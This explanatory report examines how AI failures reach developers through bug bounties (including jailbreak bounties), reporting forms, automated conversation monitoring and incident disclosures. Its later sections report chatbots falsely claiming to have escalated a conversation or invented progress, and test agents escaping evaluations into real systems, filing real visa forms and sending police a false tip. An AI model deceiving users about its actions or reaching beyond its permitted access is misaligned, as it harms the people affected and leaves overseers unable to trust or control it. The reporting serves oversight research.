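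Google objects to paying for jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, reported in October 2025 that Google considered a reward program the wrong format for content problems, though it still encouraged researchers to report them. Piao and colleagues compare the dispute to older software. Nobody expects a company to stop its spell-checker from correcting an abusive letter, so a company that excludes abusive output from its bounty is applying the same standard to a new product.

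The argument is stronger for hallucination in general than for some particular hallucinations. Suppose the benefits chatbot tells everyone who asks that the income limit is $1,500 a month when it is $1,800. The error is specific, anyone can reproduce it, and the developer might be able to fix it by correcting a document the chatbot consults. The error meets the vendors' own test for a suitable bounty report, but a rule against hallucinations would still exclude it.

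Reports that a bounty program sensibly excludes still need somewhere to go. Eight companies, including OpenAI at the time, sent people with AI issues to a form, an email address or a button in the product, and none paid for these reports. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track trends through dedicated safety reports and by monitoring product use, though they don't argue that bounties should cover every content problem. Tracking trends would suit harms that become clear only when many people report them.

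An unpaid form, however, attracts different people. Professional researchers have less reason to spend a week documenting a problem without pay, and ordinary users rarely have the time or skill to test a chatbot systematically. The developer may receive many vague complaints about content and a few excellent reports about security. Engineers would find the security reports easier to act on even if the company cared equally about both.

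The study covers only the programs' rules, so it can't show how many excluded flaws companies fixed. Cursor's patch shows that a company can fix an AI flaw its policy doesn't mention. Piao and colleagues also cite a case in which researchers reported a weakness in several companies' commercial language models. The researchers received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the weakness at the time.

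### How the rules compare with incidents and research

Piao and colleagues compared bounty rules with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database involving 47 of the companies. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 percent of the incidents, but only about 5 percent of the 264 companies accepted reports of these. Security vulnerabilities and a lack of capability or robustness, which are closer to what the policies cover, accounted for 29 percent. Model theft and attacks that fool a model with altered inputs were prominent in the policies of Amazon, Meta and Microsoft but made up less than 10 percent of incidents.

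OpenAI, for example, accounted for about a quarter of the company mentions in misinformation incidents, but its policy placed such issues "strictly out of scope". ChatGPT's popularity may explain much of that share, because people notice more errors in a product that more people use.

Incident reports and bug bounty submissions are both biased samples of AI failures. A company may quietly fix a security flaw before any journalist hears of it, so content problems are probably a smaller share of all failures than of reported incidents. Bounty rules bias submissions the other way, toward security flaws. The true mix may lie somewhere between the two, but neither source is enough to determine where.

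Piao and colleagues also compared the rules with 260 papers on AI security and safety presented at four major security conferences between 2020 and 2024. More than half concerned attacks on the model itself, such as extraction or tampering with its training data. The choice of conferences affects this result, because researchers who study discrimination or psychological harm usually publish elsewhere. Still, the comparison suggests that companies wrote their rules around the problems security researchers study. Those researchers are also the most likely to take part in bounty programs, which would reinforce the emphasis on technical flaws.

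Even for those flaws, companies were slow to update their rules. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but Google and Microsoft were the first companies in the study to state that such attacks were in scope, in 2023. General security rules may have covered these attacks earlier. Companies responded faster to problems with chatbots, and the software company Asana was inviting reports of prompt injection in 2020.

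### Paying people to look for chosen harms

A bounty also affects which flaws people look for. OpenAI now runs three programs with very different rewards.

| OpenAI program | Main targets | Top reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Vulnerabilities in products such as ChatGPT | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Public |
| Safety | Hijacked agents, leaks of company secrets, evasion of account bans | $7,500 | Public |
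| Biology | Jailbreaks that defeat a set of biosafety questions | $50,000 | Approved applicants |

The Safety Bug Bounty, which opened to the public on March 25, 2026, accepts reports of problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities, but it excludes jailbreaks. It mostly covers agents, which are AI systems that browse the web or carry out other tasks for a user. Some of the listed problems, such as leaks of proprietary information about how a model reasons, mainly harm OpenAI.

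OpenAI may also reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and the researcher can propose "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The wrong income limit might qualify, but the researcher would have to show that people were losing money and suggest a fix, which is much more work than pressing a thumbs-down button. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the $7,500 reward is for severe, consistently reproducible issues with clear recommendations for fixing them, and OpenAI has discretion over what to pay.

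Few people seem to have earned much from the program. The forum post found that it had rewarded only six vulnerabilities and paid an average of $250, its minimum, over the latest three months. The post mainly attributes this to OpenAI's systems already being fairly robust, but it also considers whether too few researchers knew about the program or OpenAI interpreted the rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish the reports it accepts and rejects.

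The biology bounty has a much narrower target. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened for applications in April. It offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak, here meaning a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five questions in a fixed biosafety set. In July OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants must describe their experience and sign a nondisclosure agreement.

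The difference in rewards gives researchers a reason to choose biology. Suppose a researcher thinks a week's work has a 2 percent chance of winning $50,000 in the biology program, or a 50 percent chance of winning $250 in the safety program. The expected reward is $1,000 in the biology program and $125 in the safety program. A week spent documenting wrong benefits advice would probably earn nothing. These odds are invented. But if many researchers reason this way, OpenAI will learn more about biological risks and less about everyday errors, regardless of how common each is.

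The company may intend this. If an AI helped someone with a biological weapon even once, it could contribute to a catastrophe, so waiting for the public to report the failure would be dangerous. A channel that deliberately over-represents rare and extreme harms can be valuable, as long as nobody uses its results to judge which harms are most common.

The biology bounty also weakens the claim that jailbreaks don't suit a bounty. OpenAI made them suitable by choosing the questions in advance, so that reviewers could tell whether an attempt had succeeded. Anthropic has done something similar in the program the forum post describes, with rewards of up to $35,000. A company could apply the same method to benefits advice by choosing 50 questions whose answers are set by law and paying for reports of how ordinary users can reliably get wrong answers. Whether a company excludes everyday errors therefore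 depends partly on how much it is willing to spend on finding them.

Secrecy makes the results hard to evaluate. The nondisclosure agreement for the April program covered prompts, the model's answers and all findings. This keeps dangerous methods away from people who might use them, but it also stops participants from telling the public whether OpenAI fixed what they found. OpenAI announced the higher reward without reporting how many people had tried or succeeded.

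### Bounties for bias

Some bounties have accepted reports of bias, which most programs exclude. Longpre and colleagues mention two early examples, Twitter's bounty for bias in its image-cropping algorithm and a bounty for bias against queer people run by the group Queer in AI. The travel company Skyscanner, one of the companies Piao and colleagues studied, gave researchers a sample query for testing its AI for bias.

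A bias report usually needs different evidence from a security report. For example, a researcher might send a hiring tool 1,000 applications under one set of names and the same 1,000 under another. Suppose the tool recommends 500 of the first group for an interview and 400 of the second. No single rejection would prove bias, but chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 100,000 tests. A reviewer can reproduce the bias by repeating the experiment, even though the result for any one applicant might change.

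Organizers of an event at the DEF CON 32 hacker conference tried a similar approach with language models. Longpre and colleagues report that participants received documents describing each model's intended use and limits, then prepared statistically valid reports of flaws. An independent panel settled disputes. This process doesn't make flaws easier to repair, but it addresses two of the vendors' objections, because the documents define the expected behavior and the statistics show whether a failure is more than a fluke.

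Bias bounties also reach different people, including members of affected groups, who may recognize a harm that a security researcher would overlook. But they still have to hear about the program and have time to take part, and the organizer chooses which system and biases to examine. These examples show that a bounty can collect evidence of bias, but there is no comparable evidence on how often companies then fix it.

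### One form for many recipients

Researchers who find a flaw that no bounty covers, or one that affects several developers, have to look for other places to report it. Only three of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed allow anonymous reports. The forms range from 7 fields for OpenAI's bounty on Bugcrowd to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, which collects reports of attacks on AI systems.

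A short report form is easier to complete but may leave out the model version or the steps that produced the failure, so engineers can't reproduce it. A long form gives engineers more information but discourages people who aren't paid to fill it in. Longpre and colleagues found little sign that developers shared reports with competitors, so someone who found a flaw in five companies' models might have to complete five forms.

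To reduce this work, FLARE-AI offers a single form that can send the same report to several developers, agencies and databases. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The form accepts reports of any flaw, hazard, vulnerability or incident. Reporters first state whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. Because merely possessing such material can be a crime, FLARE-AI directs those reporters to the proper authorities and blocks the normal submission.

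The answers to the other two questions determine what the form asks next, so someone reporting wrong benefits advice wouldn't have to describe an attacker's methods. Reporters must fill in only 6 fields but can fill in up to 30. FLARE-AI then produces the report in a format that recipients' software can read, and the reporter chooses where to send it.

The form should help with reports that go missing because people don't know where to send them or give up halfway through. It can't make recipients accept reports, so a developer that excludes hallucinations from its bounty could still decline to pay for or act on a complete report of one. Longpre and colleagues had security researchers test early versions by reporting real flaws they had found earlier, but haven't yet measured whether the form increases reporting or speeds up repairs. By default, the form doesn't store reports centrally. This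 protects reporters and gives attackers less to steal, but it also means the form won't produce a record of which reports led to a fix.

Easier reporting could also produce more duplicates. Some of the security researchers warned that slightly different versions of the same prompt or answer could flood the system, and suggested software that groups reports by meaning instead of looking for identical text.

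### When reports outnumber reviewers

Bounty programs for ordinary software already receive too many reports. On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting new reports of product vulnerabilities through the bounty program for its open-source software, which includes the programming language Go. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google blamed a large rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". The pause covers flaws in software code, not the behavior of AI models. Poireault (2026) writes in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* that Google still accepts reports about the security of the projects' supply chains, and that flaws in its AI products go to a separate program.

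Invalid reports can keep valid ones from being reviewed, even if reviewers work as hard as before. Suppose a team can check 100 reports a week and receives 100, half of them valid. It finds 50 real flaws. If another 900 reports then arrive each week, all invalid, and the team picks 100 of the 1,000 at random, it will find only about five of the 50 real flaws.

In March, before the pause, Google began asking for stronger proof because some AI-written reports described attacks that wouldn't work or bugs with little effect on security, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). It has also told bounty researchers that the best reports are short and contain little more than a way to reproduce the bug, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. Such rules let reviewers reject bad reports quickly. Applied to AI behavior, they would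 probably also exclude more of the failures that happen only occasionally or need a long explanation.

Another response is to limit who can report. In July, after a flood of AI-generated reports, GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bounty into a public and a private program (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). OpenAI has kept its security bounty open but now pays larger bonuses to researchers in the higher tiers of a loyalty program. A good record is a reasonable guide to whose report to read first, but relying on it puts newcomers at a disadvantage, including people who know a lot about benefits law or medicine and have never submitted a security report.

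## What automated monitoring finds and overlooks

Automated monitoring doesn't depend on anyone writing a report, so it can detect harms that nobody would have mentioned. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. None of the other channels could have revealed her situation before she died. However, people have to choose what the software looks for, and they usually decide what to do about the results.

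### From a conversation to an action

The company first chooses categories, such as fraud or self-harm. A classifier or a larger AI model then scores how likely each conversation is to belong in each category, and flags those that score above a threshold. Some flags trigger an automatic response, such as a refusal or a crisis line number. Others go to human reviewers, who may dismiss the flag, ban the account, alert a parent or contact the police.

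Even when automated monitoring flags a problem, the people who decide how to respond can fail to prevent harm. In June 2025 a ChatGPT user described gun violence in enough detail for OpenAI's automated system to flag the conversations. Employees raised alarms and the company debated whether to contact the police, according to AI Digests' *OpenAI Flagged a Shooter's Violent AI Chats Months Before the Attack* (2026), which summarizes press reports. In February 2026 the user carried out a mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Families of the victims have filed seven lawsuits, Particle News reports. CEO Sam Altman has apologized, and OpenAI says it has strengthened its rules for referring users to the police.

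The public knows about the flag only because a shooting followed, which makes it look like an obvious warning in hindsight. The reviewers would also have seen flags for novelists, angry teenagers and people asking about the news.

### Rare harms and false alarms

Real threats are hard to pick out. Suppose people have a million conversations a day with a chatbot, and in 100 of them someone is seriously planning violence. The company can set the threshold for flagging a conversation at one of three levels.

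| Threshold | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 90% |
| Medium | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% | 70% |
| High | 40 | 100 | 29% | 40% |

Recall is the share of real cases that the software flags, and precision is the share of flags that are real cases. At the low threshold, the software wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless conversations. Because there are about 10,000 harmless conversations for every real case, false alarms outnumber real cases by more than 100 to one.

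Suppose the reviewers can read 200 conversations a day. If they used the low threshold and picked flags at random, they would find about two of the 100 real cases. With the high threshold, they could read all 140 flags and find 40. They would sensibly choose the high threshold, and 60 real cases a day would go unread because the team is too small to read every flag from the low one. Reading the highest-scoring conversations first would have much the same effect.

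A bigger team would find more real cases, but with diminishing returns. Lowering the threshold from high to medium would mean reading 31 more conversations for each additional real case, and lowering it from medium to low would mean reading about 450.

Even a correct flag may be useless if it sits in a backlog, because a reviewer who reads about a crisis a week later can do little about it. OpenAI's reviewers seem to have this problem. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that goes through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones.

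### What companies choose to look for

The choice of categories can matter more than the threshold. When ChatGPT was drawing some users into delusions in spring 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI therefore did not see how many disturbing conversations were happening. Even a perfect fraud detector would not flag a user whom ChatGPT has convinced that he must save the world, because he isn't defrauding anyone.

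According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, OpenAI already had suitable classifiers, which Steven Adler later ran on Allan Brooks's conversation, but it had not committed to using them.

ChatGPT also told Brooks about a reporting channel that did not exist. After he realized what had happened, he told the chatbot that OpenAI needed to know so it could protect other users. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) recounts that ChatGPT said it would escalate the conversation, and claimed that his distress had automatically triggered an internal flag and that the conversation was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident". Fortune reported that none of this was true. Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, still briefly wondered whether ChatGPT had gained this ability. A less persistent user might have believed the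 claims and never contacted the company.

OpenAI has since added categories, including self-harm in 2025 and, for alerts to parents, eating disorders in August 2026. On October 30, 2026, it announced further limits on what ChatGPT says about violence, listed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence. The company is also working on automated ways to intervene earlier when someone seems to be fixating on harming others.

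The searches for self-harm and the stricter rules on violence both came after deaths, press coverage and lawsuits. This timing suggests that public outcry can affect repairs indirectly, by adding a category to the monitoring, although it doesn't prove that the publicity caused these changes. The effect could outlast the news coverage, since the software keeps scanning. Monitoring shaped this way would also share the biases of the news. Wrong advice about welfare benefits, for example, has never caused a scandal on this scale, so it is less likely to have its own category.

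Human investigators can follow a case beyond the category of misuse they started with. In OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), an inquiry into AI-written social media posts led to a fake research institute whose website contained copied academic work and an index that rated Russia favorably. The campaign appears to have reached relatively small audiences. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes similar cases, including a Russian content farm and a scam network that used an automated chatbot to entrap its targets. These reports are good evidence of what the investigators look for, but they don't show which misuse does the most damage.

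### Alerts that failed to reach parents

Outsiders can't inspect a company's thresholds, but they can sometimes test them by creating accounts and waiting for a response. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* used this method to test the alerts OpenAI sends parents when it detects a high-risk situation in a teenager's chats. The nonprofit tested ChatGPT between July and September 2026, before and after OpenAI launched its version for teenagers on August 18.

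In one test, the researchers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account. They posed as four fictional teenagers, aged 13 to 17, who were dealing with suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and they disclosed these problems explicitly from the first few exchanges. OpenAI's target was to notify parents within an hour, but no alerts arrived.

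A longer set of tests, which ran for weeks, produced four alerts.

| | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts on the linked account that received alerts | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists had judged to warrant a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts received | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis-level disclosure | Within the hour of testing on the topic |

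Four in 792 isn't a valid measure of recall, because OpenAI presumably doesn't intend to send a parent hundreds of messages. But neither alert after the launch gave the time of the conversation that triggered it, and neither was repeated as the testers kept discussing the same subjects.

Common Sense Media concludes that the alerts depend on an account's accumulated history, not on how serious any single disclosure is. After reading a draft, OpenAI said that alerts work only once a parent's and a teenager's accounts have been linked for about three hours. Some test accounts had been linked for less time than that, but others had been linked for longer, so the waiting period can't explain every missing alert.

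The evidence that alerts fail on new accounts is therefore fairly strong. The evidence about why is weaker, because the accounts that received alerts had long histories but were also paid, while the new ones were free. Common Sense Media suspects that a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for months and then mentions a crisis for the first time would be no better protected than one with a new account, but it didn't test this.

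OpenAI may have reasons to set a high threshold. A false alarm could frighten a family, and even a correct one could put a child in danger. One of the invented teenagers lived with an abusive father and told the chatbot that she would be at risk if it contacted him. But these reasons don't explain why one alert took three days. Common Sense Media also found that AI mental health apps designed for teenagers prompted a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure. Such apps have an easier task in one respect, because a much larger share of their users are in distress, so they raise fewer false alarms for each real case.

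Many teenagers are missed whatever the alert threshold is, because alerts go only to parents who have linked their accounts. Common Sense Media wrote before the tests that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. OpenAI also tries to recognize teenagers who have registered as adults, but in repeated tests over many days, adult accounts never switched to the teenage version, even when the tester claimed to be 13.

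Parents who take OpenAI's announcements at face value will expect the chatbot to report that a child is in trouble, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Harrison Dupré (2026) in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*. They could take the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well. OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to a help page, the only change concerning the alerts that Common Sense Media attributes to its review. This corrects the product's description but doesn't make the alerts more sensitive.

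### Searching for worsening moods

Categories work poorly for failures that nobody has anticipated. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an attempt at OpenAI to find such failures from users' reactions. The idea is that people who get bad help tend to become frustrated, anxious or discouraged, even if they don't complain or know what went wrong.

OpenAI used reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, as "AI judges" to review millions of past ChatGPT conversations in several languages. The judges looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse and checked whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might have caused the change. They explained each problem they found, quoted the evidence, and grouped similar problems to identify common patterns. OpenAI did not train ChatGPT to keep users in a good mood, which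 could have encouraged flattery.

Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Sheahan gives seven examples of what the judges found.

| What ChatGPT did | How the user reacted | Violation of the Model Spec? |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on outdated sources about an earthquake and insisted there had been none nearby | Questioned the answer several times | Yes |
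| Gave increasingly harsh advice on how to make a girl cry | Grew anxious about getting a response from her | Yes |
| Promised to work in the background and invented progress | Waited for hours and grew frustrated | Yes |
| Polished a message asking someone for a gift card | Expressed distress in the message itself | Probably not |
| Guaranteed that its prompts would get past content filters | Grew frustrated when they failed | Yes |
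| Wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows after an ambiguous request | Reported that all the data had gone | Minor |
| Ended almost every message with the same offer, over eight turns | Asked it to stop | Borderline |

Few of these failures would make the news or qualify for a bug bounty. The repeated offers are an especially good example, because each is harmless on its own and the problem appears only when someone reads the whole conversation. Somebody who lost a spreadsheet might press thumbs-down, but an engineer couldn't tell from that rating that the macro should have asked which cells to delete.

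Searching conversations that are twice as likely to contain a violation is more efficient, but most violations could still be elsewhere. If the mood worsened in 10 percent of conversations, and those were twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they would make up only about 18 percent of all conversations with violations (0.1 × 2 ÷ (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1)). Sheahan doesn't report how often moods worsened, so the true share could be higher or lower.

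### How good the judges are

Sheahan also compared three OpenAI models as judges, using conversations from real users and from people who had deliberately tried to provoke bad behavior. The judges rated the severity of each problem from 0 (no misalignment) to 7 (most severe), and Sheahan compared their ratings with human experts'. GPT-5's ratings were closest to the experts', followed by o3's and then the older o1's. The models' F1 scores, which are high only when precision and recall are both high, followed the same order. Letting a model reason for longer also improved its severity ratings, but by less than switching to a better model did.

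The improvement came from higher recall, meaning the stronger models overlooked fewer problems. Sheahan concludes that even o1, released about a year earlier, was not good enough for this work, and expects monitoring to improve as models do. The comparison supports that expectation for three generations of models from one company.

The test scores probably overstate how precise the judges would be in ordinary use, because the test set deliberately contained more bad behavior than real traffic does. The low threshold from the earlier example catches 90 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless conversations. Its precision would be 99 percent if half of the conversations were harmful, but only 0.9 percent if one in 10,000 were. The judges' ranking may still hold, but a company couldn't use the test scores to decide how many reviewers to hire.

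Sheahan also checked the grouped problems against what people already knew about ChatGPT. The judges found that GPT-5's problems were more likely to involve its tone, which was less colloquial than GPT-4o's. This was consistent with users' complaints on social media that GPT-5 was less warm. The judges also found that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements and that GPT-5.1 was more honest and better at following instructions, which matched OpenAI's release notes and internal tests.

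This is good evidence that the judges detect real differences between models, but weaker evidence that they find what other channels miss, because agreement with social media only confirms problems people already noticed. Both methods also rely on dissatisfied users, so they would tend to miss the same failures.

### Harms that leave the user content

This search is most likely to miss failures that users enjoy. When ChatGPT flattered people in April 2025, many felt better as the conversation went on, so the method would not have selected those chats. Sheahan notes that the judges sometimes found problems users hadn't noticed, but they examined a conversation only if the user's mood had worsened, even if for another reason.

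Monitoring can miss harm to other people in the same way. The request for a gift card looked like a possible romance scam, in which someone feigns affection to get money. The software selected the conversation because the person asking for money seemed distressed, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". It would have missed a cheerful scammer. In the dating example, too, the search responded to the user's anxiety, not that of the girl the user wanted to upset.

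Other harms appear only after the conversation has ended. The error with the spreadsheet would have been hard to detect if the user hadn't come back and described the loss. When a pharmacy's chatbot recommends a double dose, the customer may thank it and leave before taking the medicine. Someone wrongly told that they earn too much for a benefit may never find out. In both cases, the transcript would look like a success.

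The search also excludes users whose settings don't allow OpenAI to use their chats to improve its models. If people with more sensitive problems are more likely to choose that setting, the remaining conversations will under-represent those problems. Sheahan doesn't compare the two groups, and a company that respects the setting would struggle to.

A company could cover some of these gaps by also having judges read a random sample of conversations. This would find fewer failures per conversation, but contented users would be as likely to be sampled as unhappy ones. It still wouldn't reveal what happened after the chat.

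Sheahan suggests that the findings can expose gaps in the Model Spec and in safety research, and that staff can escalate the serious ones. The study gives no figures on how many problems OpenAI then fixed, so its results are evidence about what gets reported, even though the reports go directly to a company that can fix them.

### Why counts rise with spending on detection

Companies often describe their monitoring by the number of accounts they have banned. This number depends on more than the amount of misuse:

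banned accounts = accounts breaking the rules × share detected × share of those banned

Suppose 10,000 accounts run scams one year, and the company detects 5 percent of them, bans them all and reports 500 bans. It then buys better software and hires more reviewers, which raises the detection rate to 15 percent, while the number of scam accounts falls to 7,500. The company now reports 1,125 bans, more than twice as many, even though scams have become rarer. A company that cut its safety team could report fewer bans and appear to have better-behaved users.

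Referrals to the police are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that it gave no baseline. Bot Mutiny adds that the company did not break the figure down. Without a figure for an earlier quarter, outsiders can't tell whether referrals rose. OpenAI had also strengthened its referral rules after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, which would probably increase referrals even if users were no more violent.

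New detection tools will cause similar jumps. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a tool for detecting abuse material. If other companies adopt it, the amount of material they find should increase at first, which would reflect better detection rather than more abuse. A company could tell the two apart by running its old and new detectors on the same month of conversations and publishing both counts.

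Banning a user also doesn't fix the model. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, some users received step-by-step guides that employees thought high school biology students could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts, which stops those users at least until they open new ones, but other people could get the same guides unless the company also changes the model. Employees kept finding problematic responses after GPT-5's release, according to the article. A rising number of suspensions could therefore mean that the company is banning users one at a time without fixing the flaw.

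### Privacy and outside scrutiny

Better coverage usually means that software, and sometimes people, read more private conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents and real prompts to show that people were reading ChatGPT users' messages, some of which contained sensitive personal information, to help improve the models. Monitoring for dangerous users has a different purpose but causes a similar loss of privacy. People who know that strangers may read their chats may stop confiding in the chatbot, which would hide crises that only monitoring can detect.

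In a post about its legal dispute with the New York Times, OpenAI described a long-term plan to encrypt messages so that even the company couldn't read them. Fully automated systems would look for safety problems. Only serious misuse and critical risks, such as a threat to someone's life, might go to a small team of vetted reviewers.

Limiting human review to critical risks would protect privacy much better than letting staff browse conversations, and it would keep people involved where a mistake could kill someone. But it would probably leave more everyday failures undetected. Wrong benefits advice isn't a critical risk, so if the software overlooked it, no person would read the conversation and notice. Volunteers who share their chats could reveal some of these failures, though they might not resemble other users.

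Companies also control most of what the public learns about monitoring. The public learned of the bioweapon requests from a newspaper. OpenAI had released a first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT by October 2026 (Chakarian, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*) and plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). To judge the monitoring, readers would need to know how many conversations the software flagged, how many of those human reviewers read, and how often the flags were right. The risk that exact thresholds might help users evade detection is a poor reason to withhold basic limits from parents, such as the three-hour wait for alerts.

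## Reports made privately or required by law

A company that finds a failure through its own monitoring usually decides for itself whom to tell. Several AI developers faced that decision in 2026 after similar incidents in which AI agents left a test and reached real organizations' computers. Journalists, police and legislators later pressed the companies for dates, so outsiders know more about these private reports than about most.

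### Who heard about the agent intrusions

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), OpenAI published a technical report, notified the EU's AI Office and let an independent evaluator, METR, investigate. METR's "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. This finding would help an engineer prevent a repeat, but a short notice of the break-in would probably have left it out.

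The news also prompted another developer, Anthropic, to start a large review to look for failures of its own, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three incidents on July 30. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while preparing material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The company might not have noticed the gap if it hadn't been preparing to share its records with an outsider.

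In a separate case, government testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publicly reported on August 4 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended scope of a test. This happened in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

OpenAI was much slower to report another break-in. On June 19, an internal agent researching medical spending got into the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI had documented the incident internally by August 12 but did not notify Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until September 10. It emailed an inbox for security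 tips from the public, where agency staff noticed the message about 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

The inbox was a reasonable place to report a flaw in the portal, and the agency began repairs within days. But the incident also exposed problems with OpenAI's agent and how the company tested it, and Services Australia's security team couldn't fix those. The officials better placed to put pressure on OpenAI learned of the incident later.

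Google told the public about its case only after a newspaper asked. In May, its Gemini model got into three companies' systems during a test conducted by a contractor, Irregular. Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). Google confirmed the incidents on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. It had not considered them examples of misalignment (Bot Mutiny, *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites*, 2026). Google says the model mistook the real companies for part of the test and stopped when it identified the error. That may be a sensible way to classify the model's behavior, but whether a break-in counts as misalignment is a poor basis for deciding whether to tell the public about it.

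Anthropic's next disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, described less serious incidents, including models submitting sensitive forms on real websites. One model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US visa form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department site and submitted that instead, as Hoefer recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). It filed 20 incomplete applications, none of which the department processed. Another model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The police criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

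| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told those affected | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | Late September |
| Gemini break-ins | May | Late July at the latest | Date not known | September 18 |
| False police tip | July 18 | Late September | Early October | October 9 |
| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | October 8 | October 9 |

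The delays had different causes. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare incident and then at least 29 more to tell the agency. With the police tip, most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about it. A legal deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened OpenAI's 29 days, but it would have done little to shorten the delay with the tip.

Such a deadline can even give a company a reason not to look for failures. Anthropic searched a huge number of transcripts and drew criticism for some of what it found, while a developer that hadn't searched would have had no findings to report.

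### What the developers changed

Most of the published changes concern testing. While it paused its evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. The software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the company said in October it had turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring was reliable. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

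OpenAI apologized and promised stronger safeguards in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that the company had introduced measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). Both statements came after the breach was public, so they don't show what OpenAI would have changed if Australia had kept the email confidential.

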